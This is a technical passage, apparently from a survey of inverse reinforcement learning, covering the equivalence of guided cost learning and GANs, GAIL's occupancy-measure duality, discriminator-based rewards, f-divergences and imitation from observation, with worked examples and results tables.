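θ_i = θ_{i−1} − P_i [∇c(demonstration) − ∇c(rollout)].

The matrix P_i accumulates information about the curvature of the objective and acts as an adaptive step size. The update is a form of Newton's method and closely resembles the extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track a moving object from noisy measurements. The algorithm can discard each pair after using it.

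Ghanem and colleagues use model predictive path integral control (MPPI) as the policy. At each time step, MPPI simulates many candidate action sequences and favours those with low cost. They ran all the methods with MPPI on standard control tasks, over 12 random seeds. The scores below are average true rewards, scaled so that the expert's is 1.

| Task | Guided cost learning | GAIL | AIRL | Recursive deep IRL |
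|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.92 | 0.934 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| MountainCar | 0.247 | 0.236 | 0.233 | 0.68 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.226 | −0.521 | −0.54 | 0.496 |
| Hopper | 0.69 | 0.714 | 0.709 | 0.803 |

The recursive method has a large lead on MountainCar and HalfCheetah, although the results vary widely between seeds. On Hopper, an imitation method called SQIL scored 0.799, practically the same as the recursive method. In the radar task, the true reward measured how precisely the radar could locate its target. A simulated radar guided by the recursively learned reward accumulated 924.78, against 423.49 for guided cost learning, 196.53 for AIRL and 153.05 for GAIL. When Ghanem and colleagues made the older methods update after every sample as well, guided cost learning fell to 0.84 on CartPole and rose to 0.10 on HalfCheetah, well below the recursive method on both.

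These scores are averages over all training episodes, so a method that learns quickly scores high even if the others later catch up. The other methods were also run with a policy optimiser they do not normally use. Ghanem and colleagues tuned them for it by grid search, but GAIL and AIRL normally train a policy by reinforcement learning. MPPI also needs a model or simulator to evaluate candidate actions, whereas guided cost learning was designed for a robot that has neither. The scores come from the policy that ran while the reward was still being updated, so they correspond to the 84.7% in the pouring experiment, not the 34%.

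The curvature matrix limits the size of the cost function because it has one row and one column per parameter. This is manageable for the small networks in these experiments, which have two layers of 16 units for the control tasks and one layer of 128 for the radar. For the 16,000-parameter cost that Finn and colleagues used for peg insertion, the matrix would have 256 million entries. Ghanem and colleagues propose standard approximations for larger networks but leave testing them to future work.

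## The proof that guided cost learning is a generative adversarial network

Guided cost learning and generative adversarial networks (GANs) both alternate between updating a model that scores samples and updating a model that produces them. Finn and colleagues proved in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that one change to the discriminator turns a GAN into a version of guided cost learning.

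### A discriminator with the policy's density built in

Let p(τ) be the density of the expert's trajectories and q(τ) the density of the policy's. For a fixed policy the best discriminator is

D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)).

With a policy as the generator, q(τ) is known: under deterministic dynamics it is the product of the policy's action probabilities along the trajectory. The network then only has to learn p, not the whole ratio. Finn and colleagues write p in the maximum-entropy form, exp(−c(τ))/Z, which gives

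D(τ) = (exp(−c(τ))/Z) / (exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ)),

where c is the cost network and Z is a single trainable number. The log-odds are simpler:

log [D/(1 − D)] = −c(τ) − log Z − log q(τ).

In code, this discriminator is almost an ordinary binary classifier. The network outputs −c(τ), −log Z is the bias of the final sigmoid, and the only new step is to subtract log q(τ) from the sigmoid's input.

The subtraction changes what the network must represent. The table uses the same four trajectories as before, with costs 0, 1, 2 and 5, and assumes that the demonstrations follow the model's probabilities (0.66, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.004). It gives the log-odds that an ordinary discriminator's network must output for each of three policies, and the cost that the modified network must output, which is the same for all three.

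| Trajectory | Ordinary, uniform policy | Ordinary, policy (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | Ordinary, policy equal to the expert | Modified, any policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.03 | −0.21 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −1.03 | −0.80 | 0 | 2 |
| D | −4.03 | −3.11 | 0 | 5 |

The optimal output of the ordinary network changes with every policy update. Once the policy matches the expert, that output is zero everywhere and carries no information about the expert's preferences. The modified discriminator also ends at D = ½ everywhere, but it retains the learned cost because the separate term log q(τ) accounts for every change in the policy. The discriminator is optimal when exp(−c(τ))/Z = p(τ), which doesn't depend on q. Finn and colleagues suggest that this independence may make training much more stable, but they ran no experiments. GAIL, which was derived separately, uses an ordinary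 discriminator. So does SeqGAN, a text generator from the same year, although the probabilities of its generated sequences were available.

### The proof

Write μ for the equal mixture of the two real distributions, ½p + ½q, and μ̃ for the same mixture with the model in place of the expert:

μ̃(τ) = ½ exp(−c(τ))/Z + ½ q(τ).

Then D = (exp(−c)/Z)/(2μ̃) and 1 − D = q/(2μ̃). Substituting both into the discriminator's loss gives

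−E_p[log D] − E_q[log(1 − D)] = log Z + E_p[c] − E_q[log q] + 2E_μ[log μ̃] + log 4.

The term in μ̃ appears once under p and once under q, which together make twice the average under μ.

Start with Z. Only log Z and the term in μ̃ depend on it, and setting the derivative to zero gives

1/Z − E_μ[exp(−c)/(Z² μ̃)] = 0, so Z = E_μ[exp(−c)/μ̃].

This is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, computed from a pool that is half demonstrations and half rollouts, as in guided cost learning. Because μ̃ depends on Z, the equation has to be solved for Z. It is equivalent to E_μ[D] = ½, meaning that the discriminator's average output over the pool is one half. Gradient descent on the sigmoid's bias finds the Z that satisfies this condition.

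On the four trajectories, with a uniform policy and demonstrations that follow the model, μ̃ equals μ. The four terms of the average are then 1, 0.368, 0.135 and 0.007, which sum to 1.510, the exact partition function. If the costs stay the same but the demonstrations are split evenly between the two lowest-cost trajectories, the model no longer matches the expert, and solving the equation gives about 1.45. Finn and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, which requires the correct density for the demonstrations. When the model is used as that density, the estimate is exact once the model fits the expert, but can be off before then.

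Next comes the gradient in the cost parameters θ. With Z held at this value, two terms of the loss depend on θ, and differentiating them gives

E_p[∇c] − E_μ[(exp(−c)/Z) ∇c / μ̃].

Maximum-entropy IRL minimises E_p[c] + log Z. Replacing Z by its importance-sampling estimate and differentiating gives

E_p[∇c] − E_μ[exp(−c) ∇c / μ̃] / E_μ[exp(−c)/μ̃].

The denominator is the Z just found, so the two gradients are identical. This step treats μ̃ as a constant in the IRL objective even though μ̃ contains c. This is legitimate because importance weights only correct for where the samples came from, and the optimization should not improve the objective by changing that correction.

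The identity holds between the discriminator's gradient and an *estimate* of the maximum-entropy gradient, which can be some distance from the exact value. With the evenly split demonstrations and the uniform policy, the discriminator's gradients for the rewards of the two lowest-cost trajectories are about −0.05 and +0.12. The exact values, −0.16 and +0.26, have the same signs but larger magnitudes. If the policy's distribution q equals the model's, the formula simplifies to ½(E_p[∇c] − E_q[∇c]), which is half the exact gradient. The factor of one half arises because demonstrations make up half the pool and cancel part of the first term, and it only changes the step size.

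The policy's update is the easiest part. Its loss is the sum of the two standard generator losses:

E_q[log(1 − D) − log D] = E_q[log q + c + log Z] = E_q[c] − H(q) + log Z.

Since Z belongs to the discriminator and is fixed here, the policy minimises expected cost minus entropy, the same objective that guided cost learning uses for its controller. With the original GAN loss alone, the policy would instead minimise E_q[log q − log(2μ̃)], where the cost appears only inside the mixture, so this would no longer be ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus.

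### Conditions on the policy, the expert and the environment

The policy's density must be easy to compute. Finn and colleagues point out that this condition also holds for models that generate text or images one piece at a time, and for networks built from invertible transformations.

The proof also uses the current model as the estimate of the expert's density in the importance weights. The robot experiments with plates and almonds used a fitted Gaussian instead, and added two penalties on the shape of the cost. The equivalence is therefore with a close variant of the algorithm that ran on the robot. A Gaussian stays wrong if the demonstrations aren't Gaussian, whereas the model becomes correct when training succeeds, though it may be the worse estimate early in training.

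The formulas assume deterministic dynamics, but Finn and colleagues argue in a footnote that the analysis largely carries over to random dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the extra terms, which are the probabilities of the starting state and of every transition. These terms appear in both the model's density and the policy's, so they cancel in D, much as they do in relative entropy IRL.

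The cancellation makes the algebra work, but the model is still wrong in random environments, because a single constant Z over whole trajectories brings back the 2008 model's optimistic bias about random outcomes. In the shortcut example, under the true reward, the discriminator's model would give the risky route a far higher probability than the rate at which a causal-entropy expert takes it. Training would therefore move the reward away from the true one to fit the demonstrations. The policy update doesn't have this error, because after the cancellation its entropy term covers only the policy's own choices. In a random environment, the reward and policy updates therefore solve slightly different problems.

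### Convergence, coverage and uniqueness

The proof shows that the two algorithms take the same step from the same position, so if one cycles or diverges, the other does too. It doesn't show whether alternating updates reach the solution. In practice the method was hard to train. Fu and colleagues, who first tested it and named it GAN-GCL, attribute this to the high variance of estimates over entire trajectories. Large log-odds are one source of difficulty. If the model and policy differ by 0.1 per step in log-probability, the gap over 200 steps is 20, or odds of nearly 500 million to one. At those odds, the classifier gets almost no gradient from the examples it classifies correctly.

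The proof also doesn't guarantee that the policy visits the trajectories that matter. Suppose that neither the demonstrations nor the rollouts include the trajectory of cost 5. Its cost then doesn't appear in the loss. The network could assign it a cost of −10, which would raise the true partition function from 1.51 to about 22,000 without changing the discriminator's loss. A new policy trained on that cost would learn to follow that trajectory. Finn and colleagues say that their training procedure is consistent even if the generator can't reproduce the data exactly. By contrast, an earlier energy-based image model by Kim and Bengio used no importance weights and so needed an accurate generator. The weights correct for a policy that samples trajectories in the wrong proportions, but only in regions that the policy does sample.

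The cost isn't unique even when everything converges. The discriminator depends on the cost only through its total over a trajectory, and training determines that total only up to a constant, which Z absorbs. Suppose one reward adds 5 when the agent enters a room and subtracts 5 when it leaves, and a second reward omits these terms but is otherwise the same. The two have equal undiscounted totals on every trajectory that starts and ends outside the room. No amount of data from such trajectories could distinguish them, but an agent that could no longer leave the room would behave differently under the two.

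### Covering modes and seeking them

If the policy's density is available, one could skip the adversarial game and maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations, as behavioural cloning does. Finn and colleagues argue that the game can still be worthwhile when the policy is too simple to reproduce the expert's whole distribution. Likelihood training minimises KL(p‖q), where p is the expert's distribution and q is the policy's, and this becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to something the expert does. Training the policy against a learned cost minimises KL(q‖p), where p is now the distribution defined by that cost, and this penalises the policy for doing what the expert would not.

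Suppose demonstrators pass an obstacle one metre to the left half the time and one metre to the right otherwise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m on each side. Suppose also that the learned cost describes them perfectly, but the policy can only produce a single Gaussian over sideways position. The Gaussian with the highest likelihood is centred on the obstacle and has a standard deviation of about one metre. The alternative is a narrow Gaussian on one side.

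| Policy | KL(p‖q), likelihood training | KL(q‖p), training on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, centred on the obstacle | 0.94 | 3.7 |
| Narrow, on one side | 24.3 | 0.69 |

The wide policy puts 38% of its probability within half a metre of the obstacle's centre, where the demonstrators almost never go. The narrow policy's behaviour always resembles an expert's, but it has a penalty of 0.69, or log 2, because it leaves out half of what experts do.

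Finn and colleagues state that the argument requires the cost to be more flexible than the policy. The cost is still fitted by maximum likelihood, so a cost network too simple to represent two separate routes will also spread probability across the gap between them, and the policy will learn to do the same. They consider the condition realistic because it is usually easier to design a function that scores trajectories than one that generates them.

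I find the argument sound as mathematics, but the evidence for its practical importance is thin.

The paper says that the effect occurs and matters, and cites tasks where inverse reinforcement learning succeeds and cloning fails. But in those comparisons the cloned policy also suffers from compounding errors, and only the IRL policy practises in the environment. An experiment to isolate mode-seeking would have to give both policies the same practice and change only the direction of the divergence.

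Mode-seeking also makes the policy a worse sampler for estimating Z. A good sampler should visit every low-cost trajectory, but a policy that settles on the left-hand route stops producing samples from the right. Adding demonstrations to the sample pool fixes this for routes the demonstrators took, but not for low-cost routes missing from both the demonstrations and the policy's samples. So mode-seeking, which makes imitation convincing, can make the learned cost less reliable.

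### Adversarial estimation in econometrics

Economists face a similar problem when they can simulate a model of behaviour but can't compute its likelihood. They traditionally use the simulated method of moments. The researcher picks some summary statistics, or moments, such as average wages, and adjusts the model's parameters until the simulated moments match the observed ones. *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation* (Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot, 2020) replaces this fixed comparison of moments with a discriminator. The economic model is the generator, and the estimate is the parameter value at which the best discriminator does worst.

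Their result for a logistic discriminator, D(x) = σ(λ₀ + λ·x), is that the estimator is asymptotically equivalent to the simulated method of moments with the averages of the inputs x as moments and with optimal weights. A short expansion shows where the weights come from. Let Δ be the difference between the real and simulated averages and Σ the covariance matrix of the inputs. When the two samples are nearly alike, the best discriminator improves on random guessing by about

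¼ Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ.

Minimising this means matching the averages, with mismatches in noisy inputs counting for less. In inverse reinforcement learning, the inputs would be the reward features, so a discriminator that is linear in those features matches the same feature totals as the 2008 method.

Rawat and Rust's 2026 survey applies this result to adversarial IRL and describes the discriminator as an optimal moment selector. This description goes further than the logistic theorem, in which the researcher selects the moments by choosing the inputs and the discriminator only weights them. A neural network discriminator does construct its own moments, because its last layer is a logistic regression on features computed by the earlier layers. *Generative Predictive Distributions for Time Series* (2026) similarly describes the discriminator as an adaptive test function that searches for the differences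 that best distinguish real from simulated data.

In simulations, Kaji and colleagues estimated the centre of a distribution from 200 observations using eleven moments. The standard error of the simulated method of moments was eight times that of maximum likelihood, while the adversarial estimator's was three times. The simulated method of moments and the adversarial estimator are equivalent in the limit, so the gap between them is a small-sample effect. In a model of workers choosing between two sectors, a logistic discriminator could identify one correlation only after they added the product of the two periods' wages to its inputs. A network with ten hidden units, given only the raw wages and choices, produced comparable estimates, though they were more dispersed overall. Kaji and colleagues also applied the method to the savings of elderly Americans and found that the wish to leave a bequest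 matters at all levels of wealth.

Adversarial IRL rarely meets the theory's conditions. The theory assumes independent observations, and Kaji and colleagues say it doesn't cover time series. Whole trajectories from different people could count as independent, but successive steps of one trajectory can't. The economic model must have a limited number of parameters, and the simulated sample must grow at least as fast as the real one. Estimation must find a near-global minimum, re-optimising the discriminator for every candidate parameter value, and the loss must track the ideal loss closely as the parameters change. Full efficiency also requires a correct economic model, a discriminator rich enough to approximate the ideal one, and many more simulated observations than real ones. With equal numbers of each, the variance is twice that of maximum likelihood. If the model is wrong, the estimate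 converges at the usual rate to the parameters that minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The methods also differ in that the economic one treats preferences as parameters of the generator and uses a discriminator that can be discarded, whereas guided cost learning makes the reward part of the discriminator. Its generator is a neural network or controller whose parameters have no economic meaning. The efficiency theorem applies to the generator's parameters. It would also apply to a reward if the generator were the optimal policy for that reward, recomputed for each candidate, and if no two candidate rewards produced the same behaviour.

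## Generative adversarial imitation learning on simulated bodies: a policy without a lasting reward

After the pouring experiment, Finn and colleagues advised keeping the policy and discarding the learned cost. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned the need to fit a cost at all when the aim is only to act like the expert. Fitting one takes a lot of computation, and one must still work out which actions it favours. Their method, GAIL, trains a policy against an ordinary discriminator. It imitates very well from few demonstrations, but its discriminator cannot be reused as a reward, and both results follow from the same mathematics.

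### Occupancy measures

Ho and Ermon describe a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair. The *occupancy measure* of a policy π is

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s | π), summed over time steps t,

which is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Suppose an agent starts in room A, leaves for room B with probability ½ at each step, and then stays in B forever. With γ = 0.9, its discounted visits to A total 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82, split evenly between staying and leaving. The other 8.18 of the total of 10 belong to B.

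The expected total cost of a policy is Σ ρ_π(s,a) c(s,a), which is linear in ρ. The valid occupancy measures form a convex set, defined by the requirement that the visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all states. One can recover the policy from its occupancy measure using π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ ρ(s,a'), where the sum is over actions a'. This recovery works only in states that the policy visits, which matters once several agents interact.

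### Inverse reinforcement learning as a dual problem

Ho and Ermon start from maximum causal entropy IRL, so their theory does not share the 2008 model's optimism about random outcomes. They allow the cost to be any function of state and action, and add a convex penalty ψ(c), the *regulariser*, to stop so flexible a cost from overfitting. The problem is to

maximise over c: −ψ(c) + min over π of (E_π[c] − H(π)) − E_expert[c],

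where H is the causal entropy. Reinforcement learning on the resulting cost then finds the policy that attains the inner minimum.

Suppose first that ψ is constant, so that it has no effect. Now take a problem that doesn't mention costs: among all valid occupancy measures, find the one with the highest causal entropy, subject to ρ(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every pair, where ρ_E is the expert's. The answer is obviously ρ_E, but the standard method of solving such a problem is informative. It attaches a Lagrange multiplier c(s,a) to each constraint and forms

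L(ρ,c) = −H(ρ) + Σ c(s,a) (ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)).

The *dual* problem is to maximise over c the minimum of L over ρ, which is exactly the IRL objective, so the costs that IRL finds are the multipliers. Because −H is strictly convex in ρ and the valid set is convex, the original problem and its dual have the same optimal value, and ρ_E is the only ρ that minimises L at the best c. Minimising L with c held fixed is reinforcement learning on the cost c. IRL followed by reinforcement learning therefore returns a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure.

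A multiplier acts as a penalty on an action, and it rises when the policy takes that action more often than the expert does. Suppose each episode is a single choice between two levers, and the expert pulls the left one 80% of the time. The multipliers stop changing when the left lever's reward exceeds the right one's by log 4, about 1.39, because the best policy with an entropy bonus then also pulls the left lever 80% of the time.

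For a general ψ the argument is the same, except that the penalty stays in the function. One may swap the order of the maximum and the minimum, since the function is convex in ρ and concave in c. The maximum over c is then

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over c of Σ c(s,a) (ρ_π(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)) − ψ(c),

which mathematicians call the convex conjugate of ψ. The final policy minimises ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π). In other words, choosing a regulariser for the cost amounts to choosing a measure of distance between the policy's visits and the expert's, and one can minimise that distance directly.

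### From a distance to a classifier

The constant regulariser is not useful in a large environment, because a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most state-action pairs and a policy that matched the demonstrations exactly could never visit them. Older apprenticeship methods correspond to a regulariser that is zero for costs linear in some chosen features and infinite for all others. These methods scale well, but they can fail to imitate the expert if no cost in that class explains the expert's behaviour.

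Ho and Ermon's regulariser allows any negative cost and charges the average over expert pairs of g(c) = −c − log(1 − eᶜ), which becomes large when the expert's cost is close to zero. Its conjugate takes only a few lines to work out. For a single state-action pair, the quantity to maximise is

(ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ρ_E g(c) = ρ_π c + ρ_E log(1 − eᶜ).

Any negative cost can be written as c = log(1 − D) for some D between 0 and 1. Substituting and summing over all pairs gives

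ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over D of E_expert[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)].

This is the objective of a GAN discriminator, with D(s,a) the probability that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use D for the probability that it came from the policy, so D and 1 − D are swapped in their formulas.) As in any GAN, the best D is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), and the maximum is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to constants. Ho and Ermon chose the regulariser because it has this conjugate. Unlike the smoothness penalties in guided cost learning, it encodes no assumption about which rewards are plausible.

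In the IRL objective, an inner minimum over policies of expected cost minus entropy replaces the partition function Z. This minimum equals −log Z when there is a single starting state, the dynamics are deterministic and there is no discounting. Guided cost learning estimates Z from weighted rollouts whenever it updates the cost. GAIL holds the policy fixed while it updates the discriminator D, so the update needs only two unweighted averages, one over demonstrations and one over rollouts, and no normalizing constant. Policy training handles the minimization over policies. For a fixed policy, the best D measures how that policy differs from the expert, but the corresponding cost solves the IRL problem only when both the policy and D are optimal.

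### The algorithm

1. Start with a randomly initialised policy network and discriminator network.
2. Run the policy in the environment and record a batch of state-action pairs.
3. Take one gradient step on the discriminator to increase E_expert[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)].
4. Give each pair in the batch the reward −log(1 − D(s,a)) and improve the policy with one step of reinforcement learning, adding an entropy bonus with weight λ.
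5. Go back to step 2, and return the policy at the end.

For step 4, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies so that a noisy gradient can't ruin the policy in one update. The reward is always positive, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that the agent therefore also receives reward simply for surviving.

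### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks. Three were classic small problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The other six ran in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They ranged from Reacher, a two-joint arm that moves its tip to a target, to Humanoid, which has 376 observed quantities and 17 actuators. Ho and Ermon used TRPO to train the expert policies on each task's true cost.

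Each demonstration held only about 50 state-action pairs. The learners received 1 to 10 demonstrations on the classic tasks, 4 to 25 on most of the MuJoCo tasks, and 80 to 240 on Humanoid. The baselines were behavioural cloning and two apprenticeship methods with linear costs, feature expectation matching and a game-theoretic variant that guards against the worst single feature. Every policy had two hidden layers of 100 units. GAIL and the apprenticeship methods also had the same amount of interaction with the environment during training.

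The table rescales the scores for five of the MuJoCo tasks so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

| Task (fewest and most demonstrations) | Cloning, fewest | Cloning, most | Feature matching, fewest | GAIL, fewest | GAIL, most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4, 25) | −0.04 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| Hopper (4, 25) | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Walker (4, 25) | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.02 |
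| Ant (4, 25) | 0.39 | 0.77 | −0.46 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Humanoid (80, 240) | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 1.08 |

Across all dataset sizes on these five tasks, GAIL's lowest score was 72% of the expert's performance, on Ant with 18 demonstrations. On Humanoid it matched the expert at every size, while cloning never reached 60%. The two apprenticeship methods, which use linear costs, worked on Hopper but did worse than random actions on Ant.

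Reacher was the exception. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −10.97 and GAIL −67.23, against −4.09 for the expert and −43.21 for random actions. An entropy bonus of λ = 0.001, which Ho and Ermon didn't use on the other eight tasks, raised GAIL to −32.37, still well behind cloning. With 11 demonstrations, GAIL and cloning were about level, and with 18, cloning was slightly ahead again. Compounding errors probably matter less in Reacher than in walking, because an arm that misses its target by a little doesn't fall over.

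Ho and Ermon averaged the scores for the five tasks in the table over 50 trajectories, whereas for the classic tasks and Reacher they also averaged over seven training runs. Some of the differences on the large tasks may therefore be luck. Cloning scored 0.89 on Walker with 11 demonstrations but only 0.24 with 25, which is hard to explain otherwise. Thinning the demonstrations also hurts cloning in particular, because it discards most of the examples that supervised learning would have used. Even so, the gap on Humanoid is too large and consistent to dismiss.

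GAIL reduces the need for demonstrations but not for interaction with the environment. It needed about as many state-action pairs as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true cost, 25 million on most of the MuJoCo tasks and 75 million on Humanoid. At 20 steps a second, 25 million steps would take a real robot two weeks, whereas guided cost learning needed only minutes of motion per task. Ho and Ermon attribute the difference to guided cost learning's fitted models of the dynamics, and suggest starting GAIL from a cloned policy to save time.

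These experiments measure imitation only. The scores belong to the policy that trained alongside the discriminator, in the environment where it trained.

### Why the final discriminator is not a reward

If GAIL succeeds completely, the best discriminator outputs ½ for every state-action pair that the expert visits. The reward −log(1 − D) is then log 2 for good and bad actions alike. Both *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) and *f-IRL* (2020) make this point, and *f-IRL* concludes that such methods match distributions without recovering a reward function.

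The entropy bonus reconciles this with the duality proof, in which the cost at the optimum did explain the expert. In the two-lever example without an entropy bonus (λ = 0), GAIL ends with 80% left pulls and D = ½ for both levers. A constant reward then fits the expert only trivially, because every policy is optimal for it. With λ = 0.1, the policy settles at about 76% left pulls, and D is 0.51 for the left lever and 0.45 for the right. The rewards differ by 0.11. Dividing by λ gives 1.15, not far from the 1.39 that accounts for the expert exactly. An entropy bonus therefore preserves some information about the reward in the ideal discriminator, but makes imitation slightly worse. When λ is small, this information is so faint that ordinary errors in a trained network could easily hide it.

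*C-GAIL* (2024) analyzes the same tension as a stability problem. It defines the desired end state as D = ½ with the policy matching the expert's, and proves that this state is not an equilibrium of GAIL's training dynamics. The reward there is constant, so only the entropy bonus acts on the policy, and it pushes the policy away from the expert's.

A real discriminator is a finite network that stops training before it is perfect, so it never outputs exactly ½ everywhere. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, examined the signal that remains. They trained GAIL on HalfCheetah and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They also trained a policy from scratch on the true reward and kept its data from each stage, from clumsy to skilled. Early discriminators could tell the clumsy data from the expert's, but the final ones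 could not, and gave clumsy data *higher* rewards than skilled data. Luo and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when they train on new data. By the end of training, the discriminator has trained only on near-expert policies for a long time. Its errors are worst on clumsy behaviour, which is where a new policy starts.

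Their remedy is to average the rewards from all the saved discriminators, which makes sense because each discriminator only indicates how the policy at that point in training should change. The final policy accumulates all those corrections, so information about what the expert prefers is spread over the whole series. Their full method, DARL, also penalises the discriminator's inputs for containing information about the next state, to make the reward depend less on the dynamics.

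The learned rewards were tested by training new policies under randomly varied gravity and counting how often the learned and true rewards agreed on whether an update had improved the policy. Random guessing would score about 0.5. GAIL's final discriminator scored between 0.26 and 0.70 on four tasks, and DARL between 0.91 and 0.94. Keeping all past rollouts in the discriminator's training set, a simpler way to reduce forgetting, gave 0.33 to 0.75. DARL's scores are impressive, but each reward was evaluated on the policies it was used to train, so the methods were tested on different policies. AIRL instead builds the policy's action probabilities into the discriminator.

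### Other divergences, and why these methods beat cloning

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy and the expert is an *f-divergence*, meaning it has the form Σ ρ_E f(ρ_π/ρ_E), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. A discriminator estimates the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π as D/(1 − D), which can be used to compute a reward for any f. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) derives this reward as −f′(ρ_π/ρ_E), ignoring additive constants. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this gives GAIL's −log(1 − D). For the "reverse" KL divergence, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), it gives AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D). *f-IRL*'s objection applies to every f-divergence, since an ordinary discriminator is left at ½ when the policy matches the expert perfectly.

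Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, used the family to ask why adversarial methods beat cloning. Cloning minimises the forward KL divergence between the expert's and the policy's choice of action, averaged over the *expert's* states. Adversarial methods also match the distribution of states, and they use more mode-seeking divergences. To separate the effects of these two differences, Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL, which matches state-action occupancy like AIRL but is meant to minimise the forward KL divergence, KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π). Because AIRL and FAIRL differ only in the reward formula, comparing them comes close to testing Finn and colleagues' claim that mode-seeking matters in practice.

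With four demonstrations, the average returns were as follows.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL (reverse KL) | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL (forward KL) | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |

Matching the states made a very large difference to performance, whereas the direction of the divergence had little effect. DAgger, which also corrects the state distribution, did about as well as both adversarial methods when all three had 32 demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues call the result conclusive for state matching, but say it neither supports nor refutes the value of mode-seeking, because testing that would need experts who do the same task in several distinct ways.

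Another reason for caution about FAIRL is that it doesn't simply descend the forward KL divergence, although it evidently works on these tasks. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the divergence's direction less cleanly than it appears to. FAIRL's reward is −x log x, with x = D/(1 − D), and its average over the policy's visits is minus the forward KL divergence. But the derivative rule in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* gives x itself as the reward for the same divergence. The two rewards rise together only while x is below about 0.37. Above that, FAIRL's reward falls as x grows, and it is negative in places the expert visits more often than the policy.

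In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) studied demonstrations with several modes. They report that GAIL and cloning often interpolate between the modes, and that an approximate reverse KL method imitated such experts more reliably. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that these experiments used only grid worlds. The evidence for mode-seeking is therefore stronger than it was in 2016, but its advantage is still untested on the harder simulated bodies.

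### Imitation from states alone

A video of a person walking shows a sequence of states but not the muscle commands. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, adapted GAIL to such data by replacing the pair (s,a) with the transition (s,s′). The discriminator scores how closely a step from s to s′ resembles the expert's, and the policy is still trained with TRPO.

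The duality argument only partly carries over. Several policies can produce the same transitions, for instance when two actions have identical effects, so matching the transitions doesn't determine the policy. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the imitator to have the expert's effect on the environment, whichever actions produce it. They also omit the entropy term to simplify the proof. This removes the strict convexity that, in Ho and Ermon's version, ensured that reinforcement learning on the optimal cost recovered the expert's policy.

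In simulated pendulum, hopping and walking tasks, averaged over ten trials, their method performed comparably to GAIL, although GAIL also used the expert's actions. It beat a method that infers the missing actions and then clones them, on most tasks by a wide margin. It also beat a method that rewards closeness to the demonstration at each moment, which fails when a gait repeats or runs at a different pace. Given only images, it fell short of the expert but matched an agent trained by TRPO on the same kind of images with the true reward, so the main limitation may have been learning from images.

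Matching transitions still assumes that the imitator can make the expert's moves. *Learning from Observation*, a survey by Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a slow robot watching a fast one. When two bodies differ in this way, the usual choice is to match only how often each state occurs and ignore their order.

### How much data imitation needs

A learner that sees the expert's actions can imitate them by cloning, without interacting with the environment. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) proves that a learner that sees only features of the expert's states may need a number of interactions that grows as H²/ε², where H is the horizon and ε the tolerated shortfall, even with unlimited expert data.

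For learners who do see the actions, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) proves lower bounds on both demonstrations and interaction. The number of demonstrations must grow as σ²/ε², where σ² measures the variability of the expert's returns. This matches the bound that Foster and colleagues found for offline learning, so in the worst case interaction does not reduce the order of the number of demonstrations required. The bound on interaction shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate, so interaction should help most when demonstrations are few compared with the complexity of the possible dynamics. GAIL's advantage over cloning was largest in that regime. But these bounds apply to the hardest problems one can construct, and we can't use them to determine how many demonstrations a simulated humanoid needs.

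### When other agents respond

A single agent that matches the expert's occupancy measure also earns the expert's return under any reward function. If the two normalised occupancy measures differ by a total of ε and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the agent's return falls short of the expert's by at most ε/(1 − γ). Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) show in *Matching Multiple Experts* that this guarantee fails when the learned policies face opponents who adapt.

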